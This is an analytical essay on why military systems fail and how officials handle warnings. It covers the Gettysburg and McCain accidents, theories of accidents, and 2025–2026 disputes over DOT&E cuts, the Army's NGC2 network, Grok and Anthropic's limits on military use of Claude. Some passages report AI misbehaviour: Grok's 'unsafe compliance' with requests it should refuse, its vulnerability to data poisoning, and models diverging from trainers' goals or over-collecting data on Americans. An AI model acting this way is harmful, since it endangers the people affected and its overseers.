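The captain of the *McCain* trusted the automation too little, whereas seven years later the crew of the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* trusted failing equipment too much. Late on December 21, 2024, GMT, the cruiser fired at two Navy F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The crew had mistaken the jets for cruise missiles launched by the Houthis, the Yemeni group then attacking ships in the area. The first interceptor destroyed one jet, whose two aviators ejected and survived. The second passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet.

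The Navy published a redacted investigation a year later. In *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, an analysis of that investigation, Shukla (2026), an Indian Air Force officer, writes that the *Gettysburg* had deployed with known faults in three systems: its identification system (IFF); Link 16, a radio network on which ships and aircraft share their positions; and a system that pools their radar data. In the week before the shootdown, the watch officer's log recorded an average of 11 IFF failures a day. In the last five hours, the IFF failed five more times. The crew reset it each time and did not report the failures upward, although the strike group's standing orders required every ship to have fully working IFF.

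Published accounts differ on how much the strike group's commanders knew about the ship's IFF problems. Shukla writes that they were unaware of them, while Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) says the failures had gone "essentially unaddressed by the strike group". Perhaps the commanders had heard of earlier trouble but not of the failures that night. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* says the sailors on watch in the combat information center did not know that the IFF was not working.

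Link 16 was also down for about three hours that evening, and the crew reduced the ship's radar coverage while a helicopter landed. Some of the crew believed that all the friendly aircraft were already back on the carrier. The captain, Justin Hodges, had been surprised to learn that strike jets were now also helping to defend the ships, and had called his superiors with his concerns. The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the rest of the group. After the first shot, someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", but the officer on watch for the strike group did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

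The investigators called Hodges's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". The Navy had already relieved him in January 2025. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that the investigators also found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025), the investigators faulted the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology and not voicing concerns. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" building up in the group.

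The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to poor training, backup and cohesion, and does not mention the equipment. But one Navy officer told reporters the IFF software problem also affected other ships, and another said the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. The first officer's wording suggests that the Navy learned how widespread the problem was only after the shootdown. If so, the ship's log contained signs of a fault that engineers could have fixed across the fleet, but nobody treated them as signs of such a fault in time.

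### Complexity or culture

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have accidents however well people run them. Their parts interact in ways nobody foresees, which he called complexity, and a small failure spreads before anyone can stop it, which he called tight coupling. An organization needs central control to handle tight coupling and decisions by people on the spot to handle complexity, and it cannot fully have both.

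The *Gettysburg* case fits this theory well. The crew could probably have coped with a failing IFF, a lost data link or a radar restricted for a helicopter landing, but not with all of them during an attack. The *McCain* collision fits in part, because backup mode, unlinked propellers and a misunderstood button combined in one of the world's busiest shipping lanes.

The theory is less convincing for known faults. Testers had seen Patriot misclassify targets before the 2003 shootdowns, and programmers had corrected the clock error before the strike on Dhahran, so those accidents did not depend on an unforeseeable combination of failures. Calling them inevitable also gives a program manager no reason to fix one fault before another.

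According to high reliability theory, the right organization can prevent most of these accidents. Its supporters studied the Navy's aircraft carriers and nuclear submarines and credited their good safety records to habits such as deferring to whoever knows most, regardless of rank, and learning from small failures.

A comparison of Patriot and Aegis units gives the theory some support. In 2003 Patriot crews, who were often inexperienced and trusted the system too much, shot down two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements. An Aegis ship has a larger team under an experienced captain. Between October 2023 and the night of the *Gettysburg* shootdown, the Houthis tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times, and apparently no other American ship shot down a friendly aircraft.

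The comparison is rough, because an attempted attack differs from a decision to fire and the two campaigns were very different. Aegis crews also don't all have the same habits. The *Vincennes* had the same kind of team in 1988, but *Machine Failing* cites a report that one of the ship's officers used his screen to hold sticky notes.

The *McCain* collision also shows a problem with relying on experience. High reliability theorists value veterans who know when to depart from normal procedure. Sanchez, who had 19 years in the Navy, did so for a sensible reason, but nobody had told him what the backup mode turned off.

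### Getting used to a fault

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986 after a seal in one of its boosters failed. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA's staff had seen damage to the seals on earlier flights, and that each safe return made the damage easier to accept. She called this the normalization of deviance. It can happen without anyone hiding a problem or knowingly breaking a rule.

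This explains a good deal about both ships. A crew that resets its IFF 11 times a day or reboots its steering system every few days stops treating failures as unusual. Patriot's testers did something similar when they recorded the same kinds of error as isolated training issues year after year.

But people can get used to a fault only if they see it repeatedly. Matt Jaffe lost his argument over the Aegis altitude display before any ship had the display. At Dhahran, the program office had known about the clock error for only two weeks, and the crew did not know that it affected their battery. Vaughan's theory explains why people tolerate a known fault much better than how the fault got into the design.

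### Ding's argument about late feedback

In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that both older schools begin their analysis too late, because they study how a military runs a system it already has. He traces accidents to waterfall development, in which developers get feedback from users late.

To test this, he worked out what each theory would predict about an accident, such as who made the most important decisions and when. He then compared those predictions with declassified documents, old discussions in the RISKS forum and interviews with people who had built or tested the systems. He chose the *Vincennes* shootdown, the 2003 Patriot friendly fire and the *McCain* collision partly because other writers had used them to illustrate the older theories, which made them a harder test for his own.

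He looked especially for known faults that came from how the software was developed, that did not make the system more complex, and that training could not have fixed. He also looked for signs that late feedback had made the system too complex or confusing for a good crew to run safely. The *McCain*'s throttles are among his better examples. The survey showed that crews had a clear preference, and nobody had asked them about it before the Navy installed the screens.

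His fourth case was a success. The evacuation of Kabul in August 2021 moved more than 120,000 people on 2,627 flights in 17 days. The US Air Force scheduled the flights with a tool from Kessel Run, its own software unit, which used iterative development. The tool began to fail when there were more flights than it was designed to handle, and the team fixed it within 12 hours. Engineers tested each change in a separate copy of the system while liaison officers relayed what the planners needed. Kessel Run had replaced a Lockheed Martin project that began in 2006 and still had little contact with its users a decade later.

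Three accidents and one success can show how late feedback might lead to an accident, but not how much it raises the risk. To measure that, Ding would need to count the waterfall systems that never had a serious accident and the iterative ones that did. For decades, most American military software came from waterfall projects, so most accidents would have involved such software even if the method made no difference. Aegis itself came from a waterfall project and has been in service for more than 40 years.

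Ding acknowledges that Kabul was a single mission and that the likely harm from an error there was different. For example, an aircraft might take off without refueling support and have to land somewhere that would not accept its passengers. All his cases are American, mainly because those were the records and people he could reach. He also concedes that continuous delivery may not suit nuclear command and control.

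The remedy of short development cycles makes a ship safer only if its crew hears about the changes and has time to practice with them. Northrop Grumman kept improving the IBNS, the system on the *McCain*, after the first ships had it, so the controls differed from one destroyer to the next and the manuals fell behind.

Of the four theories, Ding's probably best explains how the faults got into the *McCain*'s controls and Patriot's automatic mode. Vaughan's better explains why people then tolerated them. Neither theory explains much about the Sergeant York gun or the Chinook, where senior officials considered the warnings and went ahead.

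### The case for going ahead

An official who goes ahead despite a warning may be doing the job properly, because a large program produces far more concerns than anyone can stop for. EDS-Scicon listed 485 anomalies in the Chinook's engine software, and British government scientists had 144 open concerns about Ajax at one time, half of them graded most serious. Most of the *McCain*'s alerts in August 2017 were false alarms. An official has to pick out the warning that matters before an accident happens, often while experts disagree. Even John Hawley could not have told the Army how often Patriot crews would make the errors he predicted.

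Delay can also kill, and those deaths are harder to trace. If a missile hits a base because its new defenses are six months late, any inquiry will probably blame the enemy or the base's commander rather than the tester who asked for another trial. On the night of the *Gettysburg* shootdown, real missiles and drones had been coming at the strike group for hours, and a captain who waited too long could have lost a ship.

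Another problem with letting every warning stop a program is that staff would learn to file more of them to protect themselves, and a rival company or service could use them to block a competitor. As the number of warnings grew, the serious ones would become harder to find.

### When a pause is worth it

A simple example shows how far this argument goes. All the numbers are invented. Suppose that engineers on a program raise 200 concerns, of which 4 are grave and 196 are minor. Reviewers flag 75 percent of the grave ones and, by mistake, 10 percent of the minor ones. On average they get these results:

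| | Grave | Minor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3 | 19.6 | 22.6 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 176.4 | 177.4 |
| All concerns | 4 | 196 | 200 |

Only 3 of the 22.6 flagged concerns, or about 13 percent, are grave. The reviewers are still fairly good at their job, since a flagged concern is more than six times as likely to be grave as one picked at random. But an official who has seen 20 flagged concerns turn out to be minor may stop paying attention.

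Whether to pause depends on the cost of pausing as well as on the 13 percent. If investigating a flagged concern would find and fix any grave fault, a pause is worth it when:

0.13 × (loss from a grave fault) > (cost of the pause)

Pausing is therefore worthwhile only if the fault would cost at least about 7.5 times as much as the pause. If a pause costs $2 million and a grave fault would cost $100 million, pausing avoids about $13 million in losses on average and is clearly worth it. If the fault would cost only $10 million, pausing avoids $1.3 million on average, which is less than the pause costs, so the official should carry on.

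The same calculation applies to lives. Suppose that a pause weakens a base's defenses and causes half a death on average. If a grave fault would kill three people, pausing saves only 0.4 lives on average, so going ahead is safer. If it would kill ten, pausing saves 1.3 lives and is the safer choice. If an investigation finds and fixes only half of the grave faults, the threshold doubles, and pausing is safer only when a grave fault would kill more than about 15 times as many people as the pause would.

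A second, independent review with the same accuracy would cut the flags from about 23 to about four, so the official would have far fewer reasons to stop. More than half of the remaining flags would mark grave faults. But on average 1.75 of the four grave faults would be missed, instead of one. That might be acceptable for a planning tool, but much less so for a weapon that could shoot down an airliner.

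The disruption from a pause is also the factor officials can most easily change, because they can often answer a warning without stopping the program. Restarting a Patriot computer took 60 to 90 seconds, and telling the next watch on the *Gettysburg* that the IFF kept failing would have taken one sentence. When a response takes so little time or effort, even a very small chance that the concern is grave justifies acting on it.

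People running real programs rarely know any of these numbers, so someone has to estimate them. That person is usually held accountable for a late delivery, but much less often for an accident years later, so they have a reason to overestimate the cost of a pause and underestimate the harm from a fault. The IBNS went to sea in 2011, six years before the *McCain* collision.

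## Government staff who questioned AI systems, 2025 and 2026

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. That September, an Army technology official warned about a new battlefield network. In February 2026, the Pentagon's head of responsible AI stepped down after his team raised concerns about the chatbot Grok.

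### The test office after the cuts

Hegseth explained the cuts in the order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), citing an internal review that had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" at DOT&E that hindered the rapid deployment of weapons. He expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. The office had seven days to notify the staff members it would lose. It also lost its contractors within a week, though it could ask for some back after 60 days.

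The case for a smaller office was that the services have their own test agencies and that GAO's 1988 audit had found DOT&E had little influence. But DOT&E officials had complained of too few staff even in the 1980s.

Sources differ on how many people worked in the Pentagon's testing office before its reorganization. A defense official quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gave 82 civilians and 12 military staff. GAO later counted 106 civilians in 126 positions, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). By either count, the office lost most of its civilian posts.

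GAO's audit *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026) examined the effects. DOT&E's action officers, who each follow a set of programs, told the auditors that they now had more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They also had trouble getting test data for about two months because a contractor managed the collection. The warning about undocumented shortfalls in new weapons came from these officers.

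The Office of Senator Warren (2026) wrote in an August letter that the number of programs DOT&E oversees fell from 265 to 173. Some left the list because the Pentagon had canceled or merged them, others because DOT&E decided they no longer needed its oversight. In February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 programs on the "middle tier" pathway, a fast track for prototypes and proven technology. The action officers told GAO that the services could use this pathway to avoid some operational tests. AI systems often change quickly and suit a fast track, so they may be among the programs DOT&E oversees least.

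By July 31, 2026, DOT&E had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its public website, including the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), issued in March. According to 24 Канал's *Пентагон закрыл доступ к отчетам об испытаниях оружия* (2026), the reason was that adversaries could use AI to exploit the data. That is a poor reason to hide the old reports, which had been public for years and which the watchdog group POGO (2026) has put back online. The worry is reasonable for future reports, since AI makes it easy to gather weaknesses scattered across thousands of pages.

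Terrill reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the reports. Their letter quotes a passage of law that requires an unclassified version for Congress, so the Pentagon might argue that it doesn't have to post one publicly.

### Directive 3000.09 and its overdue revision

The Department of Defense has a separate policy for autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. It sets out how to make failures rarer and less harmful. Programs must test such weapons, and people must be able to intervene if one starts behaving in unintended ways, according to the summary in AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. Senior officials must also approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. An engineer who doubts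 such a weapon therefore knows of two points when a senior official has to look at the evidence.

The line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is not always clear. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons that can operate fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy say the military will use them that way.

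The directive also leaves out much of the AI that the Pentagon is buying. It governs weapons, so it would not normally apply to a chatbot or a command network, even one that helps officers choose targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the directive has no specific testing procedures for AI.

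On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year, so that it would keep pace with AI. The deadline passed in early September. No new version appears to be public, so the 2023 text is presumably still in force.

### Thirty days for a new model

Hegseth had already set a faster pace for adopting military AI in a memo of January 9, 2026. He called adoption a race and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how reliably an AI system does what people intend. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney (2026) compares the memo's demands with how the services buy and approve AI.

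The memo required the Pentagon's AI office to have the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. It also set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any requirement not set by law. Companies would have to accept "any lawful use" of their models, a demand that led to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* said the order implied that the Pentagon would reconsider its earlier restraints.

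Speed has military value, and a year-old model may be much worse than the current one. But an official must sign an authorization to operate before software can run on a military network, and Courtney writes that getting one routinely takes three to six months in all three services. A reviewer who needs even two months to investigate a fault would miss the new deadline, and the board could treat the review as a barrier.

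The Pentagon can waive much of its policy on responsible AI because that policy rests on the department's own documents. These include five ethical principles from 2020, a 2022 strategy which said that responsible AI could not be a "final check-in-the-box before fielding", and DOT&E's 2024 manual on testing AI. The manual tells government testers to use data independent of the contractor's training data, so that a model cannot do well merely because it was trained on the test examples.

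Congress was asking for more review at the same time. The defense act signed on December 18, 2025, ordered the Defense Department to write a department-wide policy on AI security within 180 days. It also required the department to set up a team by June 2026 to write testing standards for AI models. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive either requirement.

### The Army memo on NGC2

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the Army's replacement for separate systems that handled artillery, supplies, airspace and other functions. It combines their data on one network, which commanders and soldiers use through tablets and other devices. In July 2025 the Army gave Anduril, which makes drones and military software, a contract of about $100 million to build a prototype with partners including Palantir, a data-analysis company, and Microsoft. Lockheed Martin built a second prototype for another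 Army division.

On September 5, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorizing the Anduril prototype, wrote in an internal memo that the Army should treat the prototype as "very high risk". *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, gives the memo's main findings.

Any authorized user could open every application and all the data, regardless of security clearance or duties. The system kept no log of what users did. It also hosted third-party applications that the Army had not checked for security. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had over 200 possible flaws that still needed assessment.

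These faults made one another worse. An intruder who stole one soldier's login could have read everything on the network, and the Army would have had no record of it. A flawed application offered another way in. Chiulli therefore thought an enemy was likely to gain lasting access without anyone noticing.

The counts of code flaws are less informative, because software scans often list problems that nobody could exploit. But the prototype did lack access controls and logs.

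Chiulli also criticized how the Army was running the project, complaining in the memo of "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight" (quoted in Pomerleau, *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*).

### What Anduril, Palantir and the Army replied

The memo became public in early October 2025, when someone leaked it to Breaking Defense. Palantir's shares fell more than 7 percent on the day Reuters reported on the memo. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. This response did not address the memo's criticism of the system as a whole. Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development.

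Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, said that whoever leaked the memo had acted in bad faith. He said in Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025) that the company had since turned on features that its Lattice software already had but the first prototype lacked. If so, Chiulli had described the prototype correctly, and much of the repair was turning on finished features.

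Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, did not dispute the findings either. He said the memo had helped the Army sort and reduce the system's vulnerabilities. In an interview quoted by The Sunday Guardian, he said many of the problems had taken days or weeks to fix and that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities.

### Expanding the network in 2026

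In December 2025 Congress considered withholding half of NGC2's development money until it had more proof that the system worked, according to The Washington Times (2025). The Army nevertheless awarded Anduril a ten-year contract in March 2026, worth up to $20 billion and covering more than NGC2. DefenseScoop reported in *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline* that in June the Army chose the company to lead the common data layer, the part of NGC2 that supplies information to all the applications. Lockheed Martin would help put Anduril's version into use.

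The biggest trial came in July, when about 10,000 soldiers of the 4th Infantry Division used NGC2 in a ten-day exercise in the Mojave Desert. A reporter who spent four days there found that soldiers liked the live tracking of friendly units and some of the AI applications. But equipment overheated, and soldiers cooled the antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Equipment also lost its connection fairly often, and some applications lacked data that soldiers needed (DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026)). Some units kept whiteboard maps as a backup while they learned to use the tablets.

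On July 29, the day the exercise ended, the Army announced that NGC2 was ready to spread to more units, starting with the headquarters of I Corps in Washington state. In the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), the division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, calls the system "functional but not optimized". Army Secretary Dan Driscoll argued that moving too slowly was the bigger risk. Testers are unlikely to have finished evaluating the exercise before the announcement, although the Army also had ten months of smaller trials to draw on. General Christopher LaNeve, the acting chief of staff, promised to drop any parts that did not perform as advertised.

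The Army was also expanding NGC2, which it hopes to supply to 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) found that the Army had no schedule by unit after 2027 and no estimate of the total cost. Equipping the 4th Infantry Division alone had cost more than $1 billion. The Pentagon agreed to produce both a schedule and an estimate.

### Did Chiulli's warning work?

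It probably did, at least for the faults in the memo. Officials with power over the system accepted the findings and said most of the repairs followed quickly. Chiulli's position helped, because the official who authorizes software is much harder to ignore than an outside adviser. The warning also came before many units had the system. Turning on access controls in a program that planned a new trial almost every month was far cheaper than refitting dozens of ships, as the Navy had to do after the *McCain* collision.

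It is hard to tell how much the leak contributed. The Army and Anduril said they had resolved the problems before the memo became public, which is plausible, since they had about four weeks. But both said so only after the leak, when they had reason to play down the memo.

There is little independent evidence of the repairs. The Army Test and Evaluation Command, which is separate from the program office but still part of the Army, wrote detailed reports on several trials. According to GAO, the command reported favorably on the AI applications, data sharing and communications in a trial in January and February 2026, but noted that the trial had not pushed the communications to their limit. It listed a review of the system's vulnerabilities among the tasks for later events, so about five months after Chiulli's memo, the Army's testers still had at least part of their security work left to do.

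More demanding checks followed. An exercise in May 2026 included cyber and electronic attacks modeled on real threats, according to DVIDS, the military's news service. Officials told Axios that every application now goes through code scans and a risk assessment before joining the network (*How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*), which would address one of Chiulli's main complaints. Monitoring tools had also isolated one application that behaved oddly during a test. Army Cyber Command said it had assessed NGC2's defenses over the past year and passed its findings to the developers.

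All of this comes from the Army, and neither the command's assessments nor a test of the access controls appears to be public. GAO audited schedule and cost but did not test the software. It found that the Army had rated both companies' prototypes as having "low technical risk". This does not necessarily contradict Chiulli, because technical risk usually concerns whether a company can build a product, and the Army saw Anduril's prototype as an extension of earlier work. But an official who saw only that rating could have approved the system without knowing that anyone had called its security very high risk.

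### What federal agencies found in Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, alongside similar ones for Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. By February 23, 2026, it had also agreed to let the military use Grok on classified systems.

Most of what the public knows about the warnings comes from one Wall Street Journal article, *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026), which relies heavily on unnamed sources. The evidence is better for some events than for others.

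| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | The National Security Agency (NSA) reviews several AI models and finds security concerns about Grok that it does not find in others, including Anthropic's Claude | Unnamed people who knew of the classified review |
| Before January 20, 2025 | The Pentagon's AI office decides against using Grok | Unnamed people |
| By February 2026 | A team at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for federal agencies, reports safety failures in Grok | A quotation from the report; unnamed people on who received it |
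| By February 2026 | The team of Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's responsible-AI chief, sends memos about Grok up the chain of command | The newspaper's description, without quotations |
| Mid-February 2026 | Johnson leaves | Johnson's own public post; unnamed people for the reason |
| By February 23, 2026 | xAI signs the agreement for classified use | A defense official who confirmed it to Axios |

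The GSA team wrote that Grok's failures reflected a broader tendency toward "unsafe compliance", meaning that without added safeguards it tended to go along with requests it should have refused. GSA officials had instructions to put xAI's logo on USAi, a site where federal employees can try AI models, but the site did not offer Grok, largely because of safety concerns. Josh Gruenbaum, a GSA official, said the agency had evaluated xAI's model rigorously and followed its normal procedures.

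In his memos, Johnson questioned whether Grok was safe and whether it met the government's ethical standards. People familiar with the matter said he left partly because safety and governance had become an afterthought as the Pentagon rushed to expand its use of AI. Johnson has not confirmed this. In his public post, he praised his team and wrote that it had been "continually faced with impossible situations", which fits that account but could also refer to other frustrations.

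### How much the Grok warnings prove

The people who described these reviews raised problems that do not all matter equally to a military user. A chatbot that helps a member of the public plan a crime is dangerous, but military staff have lawful reasons to ask about weapons and attacks. The GSA's finding also concerned Grok without added safeguards, which the Pentagon could supply.

The security concerns are more serious for classified work. People who had reviewed Grok for the government said recent tests showed it was more vulnerable than other models to data poisoning, in which someone plants false or biased material in the data a model uses. Putting Grok on a closed network would not remove anything harmful it had already learned in training. The Pentagon's AI office had reportedly also found that the sources of Grok's training data were hard to trace and that xAI had not tested its own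 model enough by attacking it.

By February 2026, xAI had released several new versions of Grok, so the NSA's findings from November 2024 may no longer have applied. A model that passes a review may also be replaced by a worse one. If the Pentagon adopts each new model within 30 days, its reviewers would have to repeat much of their work every time.

The Pentagon also had reasons to want Grok. Until then, Claude had been the only model available on its most sensitive systems, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems*. The dispute with Anthropic threatened access to Claude, so officials needed a replacement, and xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" terms. Officials also found Grok good at playing an enemy in war games. These reasons did not require officials to ignore Grok's faults, but they made it harder to wait for another review.

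The public evidence suggests that the Pentagon dismissed the warnings. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it was "excited" to have xAI on board and looked forward to putting Grok on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, very soon. He did not address the reported faults. xAI did not respond to either news organization, but after complaints about sexual images of children, Musk had announced in January that it would limit Grok's image tools to paying customers. The Pentagon may have required fixes in private or added safeguards to the agreement.

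Johnson's team seems to have had less power than Chiulli. An official who authorizes software can withhold a required signature, whereas the responsible-AI staff sent memos up the chain and depended on someone else to act. Questions about Grok's defects were also harder to settle than questions about a missing access log, because the defects were tendencies in a model's answers that may change with each version and safeguard.

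On March 15, 2026, Warren wrote to Hegseth about Grok (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). She asked for the xAI agreement, the Pentagon's communications with the NSA and GSA, and an account of how the Pentagon had dealt with Johnson's concerns. She also asked whether anyone had tested Grok as the Pentagon tests its other purchases, and what would stop Grok from contributing to mistaken targeting decisions. She requested answers by March 30, unclassified where possible. Her August letter to Hegseth about the cuts at DOT&E mentions neither Grok nor a reply to those questions.

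## Anthropic's limits on military use and the Pentagon's answer, 2026

Anthropic, which supplied the Pentagon with its AI model Claude, would not let the military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. It gave its final refusal on February 26, 2026, the same month Matthew Johnson left the Pentagon. Within a week, Hegseth had designated the company a supply chain risk, a finding that bars a supplier's product from defense systems on security grounds.

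Matt Jaffe and Nira Schwartz had each argued with an employer that did not want to pass on a warning. At Anthropic, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, himself objected, and the company could write its objections into a contract.

### What the contract allowed

The most detailed account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's 59-page *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Lin decided most of the case for Anthropic, but the two sides agreed on most of the facts she relied on.

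American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and won its two-year Pentagon contract in July 2025.

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial terms. By January 2026 they permitted analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited the two uses in dispute. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts. A monitor in Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything.

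In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing Claude's use on the GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two.

### A reliability warning and a use restriction

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly on technical grounds. It believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences.

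Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance was mainly about policy. The company argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), it also opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights. Anthropic also had one technical concern, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

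If Claude almost never misidentified a target, much of the objection to using it in a weapon would disappear, but the objection to mass surveillance would remain, because the same improvement would make such surveillance easier.

The weapons objection is therefore a warning much like those from Boscombe Down or the US Navy's testers, and tests could confirm or refute it. The surveillance objection is a use restriction. People can agree about what Claude does and still disagree about whether the government should use it that way, so tests cannot settle the matter. Lin blurred this difference in her earlier ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, when she wrote that Anthropic considered Claude "not ready for safe use" in either role.

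Anthropic stated both objections as contract terms. A contract term takes the decision away from the customer, at least on paper, whereas a warning like Boscombe Down's about the Chinook leaves it with them. The Pentagon objected to losing the decision more than to anything Anthropic said about Claude's reliability.

### The evidence that Claude was not ready

Anthropic's chief science officer told the court in general terms that models like Claude can give answers that diverge from their trainers' goals or reflect mistaken judgments in the training data. These risks grow when a model acts on its own with little human supervision.

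From December 2025 to early March 2026, Amodei also argued about the proposed limits by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On January 15 he explained the limits in detail and wrote that they came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". He added that Anthropic was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations.

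Lin's order mentions no error rate, no trial of Claude in a weapon and no standard for future models to meet. Anthropic may have given the Pentagon more in private, but its public warning was less precise than the Israeli data on Patriot's range gate and included no number that officials could use to judge when Claude would be ready. Normally, however, the people who want to field a weapon have to show that it works, and the supplier doesn't have to prove otherwise.

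The Pentagon seems not to have disputed Anthropic's technical claim. When Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said the Pentagon had many other suppliers, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. Michael discussed the substance of the warning in his emails and traded draft contract language, so the Pentagon did hear it, but its final answer was about who should decide how the military uses Claude.

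The Pentagon could also have argued that Anthropic's contract limits were unnecessary, because the tests and senior approvals under Directive 3000.09 should keep Claude out of any weapon for which it was too unreliable. That argument would have been more convincing before the cuts at DOT&E and Hegseth's January memo, which put speed first.

### From the January memo to the October petition

Hegseth's memo of January 9 turned a negotiating position into a rule by requiring the "any lawful use" wording in any Pentagon contract for AI services. The dates below come from Lin's order, Clearinghouse's summary of the case and its filings (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and Foretek (2026), *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*.

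| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 9 | Hegseth orders the "any lawful use" wording |
| February 24 | Hegseth gives Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept it |
| February 26 | Amodei publicly refuses |
| February 27 | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology; Hegseth orders military contractors to stop all business with the company |
| March 3 | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws |
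| March 9 | Anthropic sues in California and in Washington, D.C. |
| March 26 | Lin suspends the February 27 orders and one designation |
| April 8 | The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declines to suspend the other |
| June 3 | The Pentagon reaffirms the designation before the D.C. Circuit |
| August 27 | Lin sets aside the designation before her |
| September 25 | The D.C. Circuit upholds the other designation, 2–1 |
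| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |

On February 24, Hegseth threatened either to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Trump announced the government-wide ban at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline.

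The negotiations continued. On the morning of March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth's main argument was about who controls military operations. Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress sets the legal limits on their actions. If a company can forbid uses that the law allows, an unelected executive has a say in how the country fights. Hegseth called this "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

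Michael said that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander under missile attack could not wait for a supplier to answer a call. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any role in operations beyond its usage policy, and she treated the proposed call as an offer to be flexible. She may be right, but having to call would still have been a poor arrangement for a battle.

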